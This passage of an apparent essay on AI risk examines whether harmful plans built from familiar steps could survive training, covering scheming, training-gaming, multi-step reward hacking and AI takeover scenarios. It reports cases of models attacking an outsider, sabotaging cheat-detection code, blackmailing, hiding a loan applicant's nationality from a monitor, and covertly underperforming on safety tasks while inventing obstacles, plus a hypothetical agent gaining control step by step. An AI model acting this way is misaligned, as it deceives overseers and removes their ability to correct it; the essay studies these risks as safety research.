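The AISI incident is harder to dismiss as contrived, because nobody had designed it to tempt the model into attacking an outsider. Mythos 5 was stuck on a difficult task, as agents often are, and when other routes looked blocked, it took one it should not have. One could object that the setting was still unusual, because the assignment was to attack computers. A model that has spent hours attacking a simulated network might treat an outsider as one more target, much as the CoinRun agent ran past the coin after the coin had been moved.

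The replays make this reply less convincing. The new fact was that the target was a real person, and the researchers put it in the model's record as many as 16 times without reducing the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the objector can say that training had not covered the situation. But then a model's correct answers about what it would be right to do cannot show a developer that training covered a situation.

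## Why would a model that behaved well in training choose such a plan?

The coverage version of the novelty objection is strongest as a reply to the familiar-steps argument. If training covered every kind of memo, order and access request in the purchasing plan, it taught the model how to write them and, over thousands of attempts, made some ways of writing them more likely and others less likely. A plan made only of familiar steps therefore stays within the kinds of work where developers have had the most influence over the model's conduct, so the objector can ask where a harmful aim would come from.

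### Why training might have prevented it

Quintin Pope developed much of this reply in answer to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI is almost certain to end humanity. One of Yudkowsky's main examples is evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants and produced people who like ice cream. Pope explains this taste by pointing to inborn reward circuits that respond to foods of that kind. When someone eats ice cream, the circuits fire and the person becomes more inclined to seek it out. Without the reward, the taste would not have formed. Pope concludes that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions, though he doesn't say this is easy.

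He also thinks evolution is a poor comparison for training. Evolution could adjust only the genes that set up human learning, and each generation had to learn its values anew. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network during training, acts directly on whatever produces the model's behaviour. A security measure that blocks 99% of new attacks soon blocks almost none because attackers adapt to it, but gradient descent does not adapt to defeat a method that gives models good values 99% of the time.

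If Pope is right and nobody ever rewarded the purchasing agent for gaining control, the agent should be no more inclined to seek control than people are to crave a food nobody has eaten.

The better answer starts from Pope's concession that developers often use learned reward functions, and that nobody knows exactly what those functions reward. A common alternative is that a model might start pursuing something new after training, as humans did with ice cream, in circumstances its developers never tried. That may well be true, but it relies on novelty, so it cannot support the claim that familiar steps are enough.

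### Counting the goals a model might have

Pope and Nora Belrose have also attacked one of the main reasons for expecting bad aims, which Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. A scheming model behaves well during training as part of a plan to gain power later. It could have almost any long-range goal and still score well, because a good score helps it get through training, whereas an honest model needs fairly specific goals to score well. There are therefore more possible schemers than honest models, so training seems likely to produce a schemer. Carlsmith himself prefers a looser version of the argument, concluding only that the possibility deserves substantial weight.

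Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answer the counting argument with a parody. A network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible pairs, which left 99,999,008 answers open. Almost every way of filling in those answers is wrong, so by a counting argument the network should memorise its examples and fail on new sums, but such networks do generalise to new sums.

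Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some networks that were nearly perfect on their training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training on the same task produced a network that got 98.5% of new examples right. The network that training produces is evidently not a random draw from all the networks that fit the data.

Belrose and Pope say the mistake is to treat every possibility as equally likely when we know nothing about the process that chooses between them. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. If we draw an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle, then draw a random line across the circle, the chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we pick the line. It is 1/3 if we choose the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the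 line through it at a right angle, and 1/4 if we choose the line's midpoint at random. Likewise, the probability of a particular goal depends on how the goal is picked.

Critics reply that the parody counts the wrong things. If we count computer programs and give more weight to short ones, addition gets much more weight than memorisation, because a short program can add but storing millions of arbitrary answers takes a long one. By that count, networks should generalise, but the simplest goal may not be the one developers intended. Carlsmith adds that a schemer also generalises, in a sense, since it pursues the same goal before and after training.

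Belrose and Pope are right that counting possible goals shows very little by itself. But they also put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, and refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify an estimate that low. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* agrees with most of their doubts, but still argues that our ignorance should leave us uncertain about the goals AI systems will develop.

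They do offer some positive evidence against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, while a schemer has to change its behavior dramatically in response to a subtle cue. This is a reasonable argument against expecting a model to suddenly turn on its makers. It is much weaker for the purchasing agent, whose memo at step 2 could match an honest agent's word for word.

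The rewards used in training could give a model a harmful aim in at least three ways, even if the situations it meets in use are no different from those in training.

### Rewarding what raters cannot see through

Pope's advice works only if developers recognise bad actions when they score them. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, Cotra (2022) imagines a company that trains a powerful model on many kinds of task, with human raters supplying much of the reward. The raters have biases and blind spots. Whenever they score a pleasing falsehood above an unwelcome truth, training makes the model more likely to tell the falsehood.

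A model that understands how people train it could exploit this deliberately. Cotra calls this "playing the training game". The model makes its behaviour look as good as possible, and knowingly goes against what people want whenever that earns more reward. In one of her examples, which would also suit the purchasing agent, a model running a supply chain might improve the day-to-day efficiency that raters notice while making the chain more vulnerable, without their noticing, to rare but very costly shortages.

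Obvious remedies may not remove the model's incentive to game its training. If the company hires more thoughtful raters, the model still gains by misleading them, and if the company sets traps, the model gains by working out which situations are traps. Cotra argues that plain honesty can at best score as well as gaming the training, and only if training contains no situation in which the model could see that dishonesty would score higher.

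A simple calculation shows how penalties can make this worse. Suppose an honest piece of work scores 0.7, a shortcut scores 1 if the rater misses it and −1 if the rater notices, and the rater notices with probability d. The shortcut's expected score is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

This is higher than 0.7 whenever d is below 15%. If the company raises the penalty to −5, the expected score becomes 1 − 6d, and the shortcut scores higher only if d is below 5%. The larger penalty removes the shortcuts that are easier to detect and leaves the ones that are hardest to detect.

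*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) describes a crude real example of reward hacking. People trained a simulated claw to grab a ball by rating camera footage of its attempts. The claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a successful grasp. Unlike that system, a model with knowledge of its raters could behave as intended most of the time and misbehave only where it predicted nobody would notice. Ngo and colleagues call this situationally-aware reward hacking. They point out that it can be described entirely in terms of behaviour during training, so it does not depend on any shift between training and use.

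They tested whether GPT-4 had some of the necessary knowledge by asking about its architecture and training, and it answered 85% of the questions correctly. Later models seem to apply such knowledge unprompted. In 2026 the AI publication Transformer reported that GPT-6 Astra mentioned much more often than its predecessor that it was being evaluated.

Misleading a rater is much less serious than taking over a company, and Cotra accepts that employees, advertisers and politicians bend the truth all the time without endangering humanity. It would be more serious if repeated rewards of this kind taught a general aim. Ngo and colleagues suggest that raters who consistently reward convincing answers might teach a model to be convincing at the expense of the truth. They also note that many real tasks require a model to acquire resources, so training might reinforce acquiring resources as a goal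 even if every score were accurate. An agent that has practised thousands of office tasks has often done better with a larger budget or wider access. It might learn to seek these even when it doesn't need them, as an agent in an earlier experiment learned to collect keys it no longer needed, but nobody has shown that office training has this effect.

### Different aims with the same score

Feedback also stops at the end of a task. Two agents might write the same memo about signatures, one only to cut delays and the other also because it has its own plans for the higher spending limit. They would get the same score, so training on that score doesn't favor either one.

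Cotra argues that even if her imaginary model really wanted to help people, it would have had to play the training game just as any other model would, if doing so earned the most reward, and many other goals would have led it to behave the same way in the laboratory.

Training may correct short-sighted bad aims but leave far-sighted ones in place. Ngo and colleagues compare two models with the same unintended goal. The first plans only for the present, so it acts on its goal at once, scores badly, and training corrects it. The second plans further ahead. It gives the trainers what they want, because a good score protects its goal from correction and makes people more likely to deploy it, so training leaves its goal in place. They call this deceptive alignment. In their account, the model eventually turns to its real goal after detecting that training has ended, so a shift is still involved,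 though possibly a very slight one.

An objector could reasonably reply that helpful aims fit the scores just as well as harmful ones do, and that we would be making another counting argument if we concluded that harmful aims are likely because there are more of them. Most models also begin by learning from human writing, which is full of people who do a job because they want it done well and has few examples of people who secretly pursue a plan for years. Cotra agrees that a drive to help people would raise a model's score early in training. But so would drives to finish tasks quickly or to understand more of the world, and she thinks it is risky to assume that training happens to favour the helpful one.

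Limits on what feedback covers explain how a harmful aim could survive training, but they give little reason to expect one. We would have reason to expect one only if something rewarded the agent for using one step to set up a gain in another.

### Harmless steps that pay off together

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to value an action for later rewards as well as any immediate reward. This is how agents learn to plan, and they can learn to cheat in several steps the same way.

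*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. An agent earns a high total score by following a strategy its designers would not want, and the score depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. A rater who looks at one step at a time may find nothing wrong.

The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a different rule for choosing actions:

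Ordinary reinforcement learning: maximise reward now + expected total of later rewards

MONA: maximise reward now + approval

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing the outcome. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The training algorithm optimizes only one step ahead, so any longer foresight has to come from the overseer.

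Suppose the purchasing agent first writes a monthly report and then places an expensive order. A full report scores 0.6, including approval, and a vague one scores 0.5. After a full report, a manager questions the order and it scores 0.5. After a vague one, nobody questions the order and it scores 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains the agent to write the vague report, because the total reward is 1.5 rather than 1.1. MONA trains it to write the full report, because only the report's own score counts at that step, and 0.6 is more than 0.5. This works even if the overseer doesn't realise that vague reports make it easier to slip orders through.

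Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, giving both the same feedback on each step. In the first, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. It earned reward for writing valid, correct tests and then for passing them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, many of them with the same answer, so that a sloppy program could pass. Its measured score was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured score but wrote better programs.

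In the second setting, which is closer to office work, the same type of model had to summarise a loan application without revealing the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only its own summary. A second model penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. After ordinary training, the model almost never triggered a penalty, yet its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without knowing the nationality.

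The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summaries. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the summary included the phrase "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed one word to make her English, the phrase became "very little disposable income". A loan officer might write either, and nobody reading one summary alone would see a code. When the researchers switched nationalities across the data, the model's decisions changed too. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the switch and scored about as well as anyone could without using nationality.

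The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into the hole, and the camera would then detect it and end the game. An agent trained to look far enough ahead instead blocked the camera's view with one box, then scored by pushing both into the hole. The MONA agent pushed one box into the hole and stopped.

In all three settings the misbehaviour emerged during training, so it did not depend on a later change in circumstances. The loan experiment shows that training can reward a sequence of steps that each look innocent, but not that the model had any goal beyond scoring well on its loan decisions.

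The experimental conditions also favoured cheating. The researchers built each setting so that a multi-step hack would be rewarded, and they told the programming model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have room to improve it. Both language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer sequences took place on the toy grid.

### What developers would give up

MONA removes the incentive to set up a later reward, but an agent can still cheat within a single step, for instance by writing a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected answers. It can also try to mislead the overseer who gives approval. And if a model has acquired a lasting character that favours harmful strategies, MONA does not guarantee that it will abandon them.

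Approval also has to be based on judgement rather than results. In one variation on the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by letting a fixed copy of the model make the decision and checking how well that decision turned out. The hidden signals came back, because the agent learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. The need to rely on judgement is awkward for businesses, which usually prefer to judge work by its results.

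The main drawback of MONA is lower performance, because an agent trained with it cannot learn a strategy whose value the overseer fails to foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the 37th move in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. Ordinary training could discover that move because a win at Go is what the designers wanted. In a company, an equally surprising move might be a better way to buy software or to avoid an audit.

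On the grid, the researchers varied how far ahead the training algorithm looked. Looking further ahead helped when the overseer's estimates were poor, but looking too far ahead brought back the cheating. Even with quite noisy estimates, some intermediate setting produced good work without cheating. The researchers propose MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and do not recommend it for the systems of 2025, whose mistakes people could usually catch and correct.

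Most published methods for training agents, including that of Yu and colleagues, instead score whole attempts. Such training can teach an agent to prepare early for a gain at the end of the task, which is also useful in honest work. But it would produce the purchasing plan only if that habit carried over from short tasks to work that lasts for months.

### Do bad habits spread, and do good ones?

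A model that learns one kind of bad behavior in training can develop others. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where those cheats worked. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When they asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

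Further training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some agent tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in the exercise worked better. It still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, apparently because that misbehaviour depended more on what the model took cheating to mean than on the cheating itself.

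Pope could fairly say that this supports him, since the trouble began when developers rewarded bad actions. But it also shows why catching those actions matters so much, because a company that overlooked a few cheats in its programming tasks might end up with a model that is less trustworthy in other work too. The researchers chose tasks that were easy to cheat on and told the model how to cheat, so we can't tell from the result how often this happens by accident.

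Good behavior can also carry over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training that would stop models from blackmailing people in Anthropic's fictional dilemmas. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses to similar dilemmas reduced blackmail from 22% to 15%, while training on responses that also reasoned through the ethics reduced it to 3%. The model could also learn from examples quite unlike the test, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. Three million tokens of these examples worked as well as 85 million tokens that imitated the test.

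Training on documents about Anthropic's principles and on fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. When the researchers then put models through reinforcement learning, those that had started out better behaved still behaved better than the others. Anthropic's own summary, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in these tests.

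This is the best evidence for the objector, and in one way it goes beyond the coverage version, because good conduct carried over to situations that training had not covered. But the same study also gives a reason not to rely on coverage alone. Training directly on cases like the test improved scores on that test without improving the results of separate audits. A model that practises the right behaviour in a familiar situation may learn little more than what to do there.

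Two months after Anthropic reported those perfect scores, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project in a UK government test. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* describes some methods that did generalize well, which is compatible with Lindsey's claim about what often happens.

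OpenAI's results are similarly mixed. In one of its tests, a model gets a difficult or impossible task and can go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while GPT-6 Astra never did. Yet Astra often attacked outsiders in the UK institute's simulated security challenges, perhaps because it could tell they were simulated. If so, a clean record in other tests is also harder to interpret. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had this problem with Astra.

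The most relevant case involves ordinary programming. In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, after its staff had seen the model Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. The company gave Astra matched coding tasks and varied only their stated purpose. Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when the stated purpose was making AI more capable, and about 10% when it was safety research. Astra did not say that it was holding back, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance.

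The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no such gap. In Astra the gap grew during reinforcement learning, which is when, on the coverage version, developers would be shaping good conduct. OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work, some of which was troubling, such as teaching models to evade monitors. OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. Training the model to be ethical may therefore have produced the doubts but failed to prevent the concealment.

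Astra wrote worse code because of what the code was for, and it didn't say so. Writing code is among the most familiar things a model does, and training had covered the skill thoroughly, but this did not ensure honest effort. Nothing suggests that Astra was trying to gain power.

### Where familiarity still protects people

The coverage version is right about harm that is visible in a single step. If the purchasing agent had to invent an invoice, threaten the finance director or lie in an access request, training would probably have included many similar cases, and raters could have recognised them as wrong. The more often raters did so, the less likely the agent is to do such things. This rules out many plans and makes others harder by removing their easiest routes. It is also a reason to think most models will not adopt a harmful plan during routine work.

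Training protects much less well against a plan when each step is acceptable and the harm comes from the combination. Neither the memo at step 2 nor the shorter report at step 7 would lower the agent's score in a task that ended when the agent handed it in, so training on such tasks gives the agent no reason to avoid combining them. The agent might still avoid this if it has learned to care about leaving people in control, and *Teaching Claude Why* gives some hope that developers can teach this. But that protection depends on the agent applying a general aim to the plan, and a good record on memos and reports is poor evidence that it has that aim.

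Developers could extend training to cover such plans by scoring a simulated year of work, or by asking overseers to judge each request by the control it would give the agent. With either method, someone would need to connect requests made months apart. For example, when the agent proposes a shorter report, they would need to notice that its spending limit had gone up five months earlier.

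## Does such a plan contain something unfamiliar after all?

Someone could accept that every step of a harmful plan might be familiar and still argue that the plan contains something new. The purchasing plan ends with the agent having an opportunity it never had in training. The many small changes that led there add up to a very different company. And if the agent then does something catastrophic, that final act may be one nobody has ever performed.

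### A test that nobody can run

Carlsmith thinks the opportunity is the hardest part of the problem. In a September 2025 talk, he defined a dangerous input as a whole situation in which an AI system would have a real chance of disempowering humanity if it tried. On a safe input, developers can observe the system without running that risk.

Developers can train and test a system only on safe inputs, but they need to know how it will behave on dangerous ones. If they are wrong about a full-scale takeover, they cannot correct the mistake. In the essay behind the talk, Carlsmith calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". The purchasing company faces a small version of this problem. Its managers could give the agent control of the payments and wait to see whether it misuses that control, but by then they might be unable to take it back.

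Carlsmith doesn't think this has to be very hard. He is confident that his best friend Bob would not kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Engineers have also got some complicated things right on the first attempt that mattered, such as the moon landing. And an AI system needs to behave well only on the dangerous inputs it actually receives, not on every imaginable one.

He lists five difficulties that make the leap harder with AI than with Bob. The examples from the purchasing office are hypothetical.

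| Difficulty | How it could arise in the purchasing office |
|---|---|
| People may misjudge behaviour even on safe inputs, and so reward lies or cheating. | A rater gives a high score to a supplier comparison that quietly favours one firm. |
| Developers may see a fault without being able to remove it. | Training stops the agent padding its reports, and it starts padding its memos. |
| Some safe situations are too slow or expensive to use often, or do not exist yet. | A full year of purchasing takes a year to run and score. |
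| The system may be trying to mislead the people who test it. | The agent behaves perfectly until it controls the payments. |
| People cannot read a network's reasons from its internal workings. | Two agents write the same memo for different purposes. |

Safe tests become scarcer as systems become more capable. A system that is very good at hacking or manipulation has dangerous options in more situations, so a test that was safe to run on its predecessor may no longer be safe.

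Carlsmith's main hope is that developers can study AI systems far more thoroughly than psychologists can study people. Developers can test a model in an enormous number of situations, find the ones where it misbehaves and vary one detail at a time, using other AI systems to do much of the work. He thinks people may fairly soon have better grounds for trusting a roughly human-level AI to turn down world power than for trusting a human to do so. Research of this sort has begun. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It covers more than 100 ways of training, with over 250 test environments for each agent.

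To show that a first encounter need not be risky, Carlsmith imagines a model that has never met a fan of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. Developers have trained the model not to press a button that would give it more computing power, which would help with almost any task. Meeting a Dolphins fan is very unlikely to make the model press the button. Developers could check this by leaving fans of a few other teams out of training and seeing how the model behaves with them.

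This works because Dolphins fans are much like other fans. A real chance of taking power may not closely resemble anything developers can safely try, and Carlsmith accepts that safe imitations may leave out what matters most.

Developers could also try to trick a model into believing it has such a chance. A fake purchasing office would be easier to build than most fake settings, because a year of invoices and emails is only text. But Carlsmith expects a system cleverer than its testers to see through the deception and wait for a real opportunity. In the UK institute's simulated security challenges, the latest Claude models already suspected they were being tested much more often than Mythos 5 did.

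### Does the opportunity affect skill or motive?

The new opportunity hardly affects what the purchasing agent can do. It redirects the company's money by placing an order, which is no harder when nobody can cancel the order. Holding on to power could be harder. If the managers called in the police or the bank, the agent would face a kind of conflict that its training had probably covered badly. The competence version of the novelty objection has some force in that case, though by then the agent may have done a great deal of damage.

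The opportunity has much more effect on whether the agent would want to act. Another of Carlsmith's essays, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, considers four influences on this choice: how content the system is with its best legitimate option, how averse it is to the methods it would have to use, how much it wants to avoid a failed attempt, and how much it wants the power.

A simple calculation shows how an opportunity can change an agent's conduct without changing its values. Suppose honest work is worth 0 to the agent, a successful grab for power is worth 10 and a failed one is worth −100. The agent is also reluctant to use the necessary methods, which costs it c points whether or not they work. If the attempt would succeed with probability p, its expected value is

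10p − 100(1 − p) − c = 110p − 100 − c

An agent with a reluctance of 2 will make the attempt only if its chance of success is above about 93%. An agent with a reluctance of 12 will never attempt it, because even certain success would leave it worse off. If no safe test offers more than a 50% chance of success, both agents refuse every time, so their records are identical. They behave differently only when success is almost certain, which is the most dangerous time for developers to discover the difference.

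In his talk, Carlsmith compares this to an office worker who could embezzle money. The employer does not rely on the worker being perfectly honest, because security checks and the law make theft risky. If the money were unguarded and nobody could punish the thief, much more would depend on the worker's character. An AI system that gains control step by step removes the same kind of protection.

The novelty of the opportunity therefore supports the argument for risk more than it supports the objection. The competence version of the objection requires that novelty make the agent incompetent, which it does not. The coverage version offers no reassurance, because the opportunity puts the agent in a situation that training cannot cover. The dependence version is stronger, since the argument for risk does rely on something outside training. But this is grounds for dismissing the risk only if systems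 never get real power, and companies are moving toward giving them that power by giving agents budgets and letting them hire staff.

None of this means the agent would misbehave. Carlsmith takes some comfort from how well current models behave in situations somewhat unlike their training, and complains that people who worry about AI often count the failures as evidence and ignore the successes. He compares such models to image classifiers, which make mistakes no person would make but are still reliable enough to use. But he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on systems turning down power when they are smarter than people and have strange motives.

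He would base much of a system's safety on its aversion to certain kinds of action. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives the example of an agent that checks whether each possible action involves lying and rejects any that does. Such an agent does not need to want the same long-term future as people, so its developers have more room for error.

A plan made of ordinary steps is a difficult case for this approach. A rule against lying would stop the purchasing agent from putting a false figure in a memo, but it is hard to say which of the eight steps a rule against seizing control would forbid. The rule would have to cover the agent's purpose as well as the action. For example, it might forbid any action taken partly to make the agent harder to stop. An agent that took this rule seriously could apply it even to an ordinary memo, because it would know why it was writing the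 memo. The rule would be hard to teach, however, because a rater reading the memo would not know the agent's purpose.

### Splitting one large change into many small ones

The purchasing agent moves from safe inputs to dangerous ones without an obvious crossing point. The company can easily stop the agent after step 1 and can't stop it after step 8, but each change in between is small. The question is whether many small changes are safer than one large one.

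In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people cannot predict what AI systems will do once they are far more powerful than they were in training. In response, the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer agrees that such a large jump in capability would be dangerous, but argues that people can avoid it. They could first build AI systems that they trust to carry out research projects lasting about a year. Those systems would help build and check slightly more capable successors, which would do the same for the next generation, so no system would ever have to make a vastly more capable one safe.

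Clymer anticipates the objection that he has only divided one dangerous leap into many parts. He answers that the effort put into oversight would grow with the systems' abilities, so each generation would face a problem of about the same difficulty. As for the starting point, he asks why a system trained to follow instructions on year-long research tasks would stop following them on similar tasks. He accepts that it might if it believed people were no longer checking its work closely, but he thinks the evidence is too messy for confidence either way.

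Critics have answered Clymer in several ways, the simplest being that small risks add up. If good behaviour has a 98% chance of surviving each new generation, it has about a 67% chance of surviving 20 generations and about a 36% chance of surviving 50. These figures hold only if nobody repairs a failure, and Clymer expects each generation to look for faults in the next. But a generation that had gone wrong might be a poor judge of its successor.

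Critics also doubt that the problems stay similar from one generation of AI to the next. Solving one problem, such as models making up facts, may not help much with another, such as models flattering their users. A system that reliably stops chatbots from offending people may be unable to check whether a new drug is harmful. One critic compares the task to computer security, where engineers keep fixing vulnerabilities but never run out of them because new features create more.

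Another answer is that the first trustworthy system does not exist yet. Current models still cheat on programming tasks that take an hour, though software can often detect the cheating. A year of safety research would be much harder to check. A system that can do a year of original research can probably also reason about almost anything, including why it follows instructions.

Carlsmith is closer to Clymer. He thinks each generation has to be safe only long enough to help with the next, and he recommends not changing everything at once. Developers should make a system more capable while it has only safe options, test it thoroughly, and only then give it options that could be dangerous. Similarly, he says, it is easier to predict whether a kind and honest person would rob you than whether they would do so after taking a drug that made them far more intelligent.

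Clymer's argument is about successive generations of AI, but its main condition also applies to the purchasing plan, where a single agent's position keeps changing. Small changes are manageable if oversight keeps pace with the power it has to control. In the purchasing plan, oversight shrinks as the agent's power grows. The agent needs fewer signatures after step 2, and after step 7 its managers read a summary that it wrote itself.

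His argument also counts against the novelty objection. If a series of small changes can carry a system's good behaviour across a wide gap, it could also carry the skills of a system with a harmful aim across the same gap. Someone who relies on small changes for safety can't also argue that the distance from routine purchasing to control of a company is too great for an agent to manage.

### Does taking power need something no one has done?

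Even if an agent could gain a strong position through ordinary work, it might have to do something unprecedented to turn that position into a catastrophe. A common reply to warnings about AI is that takeover stories depend on inventions such as tiny self-copying machines or engineered viruses.

A thought experiment posted in 2023 as a series of Twitter polls excluded all such inventions. It involved an AI system loose on the internet that was smarter and much faster than people, could copy itself and wanted to kill everyone. The system could not improve its own design, do fundamental science or invent anything truly new. It had to follow a simple plan: make money, pay people to do things, stop rival AI systems from existing, gain more power, take control, automate the infrastructure that people ran for it, and then kill everyone. In the final poll, 34.1% of respondents thought the plan would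 probably succeed and 49.1% thought it would not. Stopping rival systems drew more doubt than any other step.

Twitter polls are poor evidence about what would happen, but the plan helps separate familiar steps from unfamiliar ones. Making money and hiring people are everyday activities. Seizing control of a country is rare, but many coups have succeeded. No one has ever controlled the whole world or prevented every rival from building a powerful AI system, so the final outcome is unprecedented even without new technology.

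It is less clear whether any single action would be unprecedented. Stopping rivals might involve lobbying for a law, buying up computer chips and breaking into networks, all of which people already do. The thought experiment can't settle this, because it doesn't specify the method. It also assumes a system far more capable than any person, which would not need to restrict itself to familiar steps. The thought experiment therefore gives only weak support to the claim that a system reliable only at familiar work could take over.

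In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put much more weight on institutions. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations change slowly, and that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on this than on its abilities. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and taking over a country is a very open-ended task.

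If they are right, an AI system could not turn money into power nearly as fast as the thought experiment suggests. It would have to wait while organisations changed their rules, retrained their staff and learned to depend on it. That would give people more time to notice and stop a harmful plan. Kapoor and colleagues urge governments and other institutions to reform, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

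But slow institutions do not make the steps less familiar. The purchasing agent already works at the pace of the company's approvals, and each change it makes looks like the gradual adoption that Kapoor and colleagues expect. A slower plan might be harder to distinguish from progress. Their view gives reason to expect that people would stop more of these plans and that the rest would take years, but it does not show that such plans must include an unfamiliar step.

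People have used ordinary steps to prepare for an extraordinary final act. According to the *9/11 Commission Report* (2004), the September 11 hijackers opened bank accounts in their own names and took flying lessons, and their money transfers did not stand out among the billions of dollars that moved every day. Official hijacking procedures assumed a traditional hijacking, in which the hijackers did not intend to use the aircraft as a weapon.

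The hijackers had never rehearsed the attack, but ordinary flying lessons had taught them enough to carry it out. Its novelty was a much bigger problem for the people trying to respond. This counts against the idea that an unprecedented final step must fail because nobody has practised it.

An objector can point out that deliberately killing people is obviously wrong, however unusual the method, and that developers train models to refuse to help with it. If an AI system's plan had to end in open violence, that training might stop it at the last step, even if no earlier step raised concern. The coverage version therefore has more force against plans that end in an attack than against plans that end in dependence. The purchasing plan needs no attack, because by step 8 the company can no longer do without the agent.

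### Would an alarm for unfamiliar situations go off?

If a plan does contain something new, a system might be able to notice it and stop. Plaut proposes training agents to recognise unfamiliar situations and ask a person for help. He and his colleagues tested this in CoinRun, the game in which agents learned to run right because the coin had always been there.

He describes the larger of two experiments, by Czempin and colleagues (2026). An agent that had trained with the coin on the right played levels where the coin could be anywhere. At each step, it could continue or ask for help. If it asked, a second agent that knew how to find the coin took over for the rest of the level. The researchers compared several rules for deciding when to ask, measuring the average score at each rate of asking.

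Two established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, Ensemble and SVDD, did no better than the simplest comparison, a rule that ignored the game and asked at random at the start of some levels. Ensemble methods usually compare the outputs of several networks and treat disagreement as a warning. SVDD learns a boundary around the training examples and flags whatever falls outside it.

The two best rules were much simpler. Under one, the agent asked for help when it gave no action a high probability. Under the other, it had a fixed chance of asking at every step, so the longer a level went on, the more likely it was to have asked. Plaut points out that this worked partly because running to the wrong place in CoinRun does no harm, so the agent could stay at the wall until it happened to ask. If reaching the wall had killed the agent, asking late would have been useless.

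Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, reported an earlier version of the experiment that helps explain why the detectors did badly. When the agent asked for help because it was unsure what to do, it usually asked at the far right wall and rarely as it passed the coin. Its behaviour suggests that a coin in the middle of a level did not make it unsure, and that it became unsure only when it reached the end and the level did not finish.

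To find out how well a rule could do, the researchers trained two more networks to decide when to ask for help, this time on levels where the coin moved. One network, which saw the game's images, asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The other, which saw only the first agent's internal description of each image, asked more often when the coin was absent. It seemed to have learned to ask near ledges, where coins were often found. Trinh and colleagues concluded that the first agent's internal description probably left the coin out. That agent could succeed in training without noticing the coin, so it had not been taught to keep track of it.

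The image contained the information needed for a good alarm, but the network that used it had been trained on the same change it was supposed to detect. Developers cannot train a network this way if they do not know what will go wrong.

### What a chain of ordinary steps would do to an alarm

CoinRun had something new on the screen, but in a plan made of familiar steps, an alarm that checks one step at a time may not detect anything unusual. Suppose a company sets its alarm to flag the most unusual 1% of steps in honest purchasing work. A year of 400 honest steps will produce about four warnings. A harmful plan of 400 equally ordinary steps will also produce about four, so the company won't be able to use the warnings to tell the two apart.

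Making the alarm more sensitive would not help much. New events happen all the time, as the theorem about imitators and unprecedented events implies, and most are harmless. Staff would soon get annoyed with an alarm that reacted to every new supplier and every first working day of the year, and turn it off.

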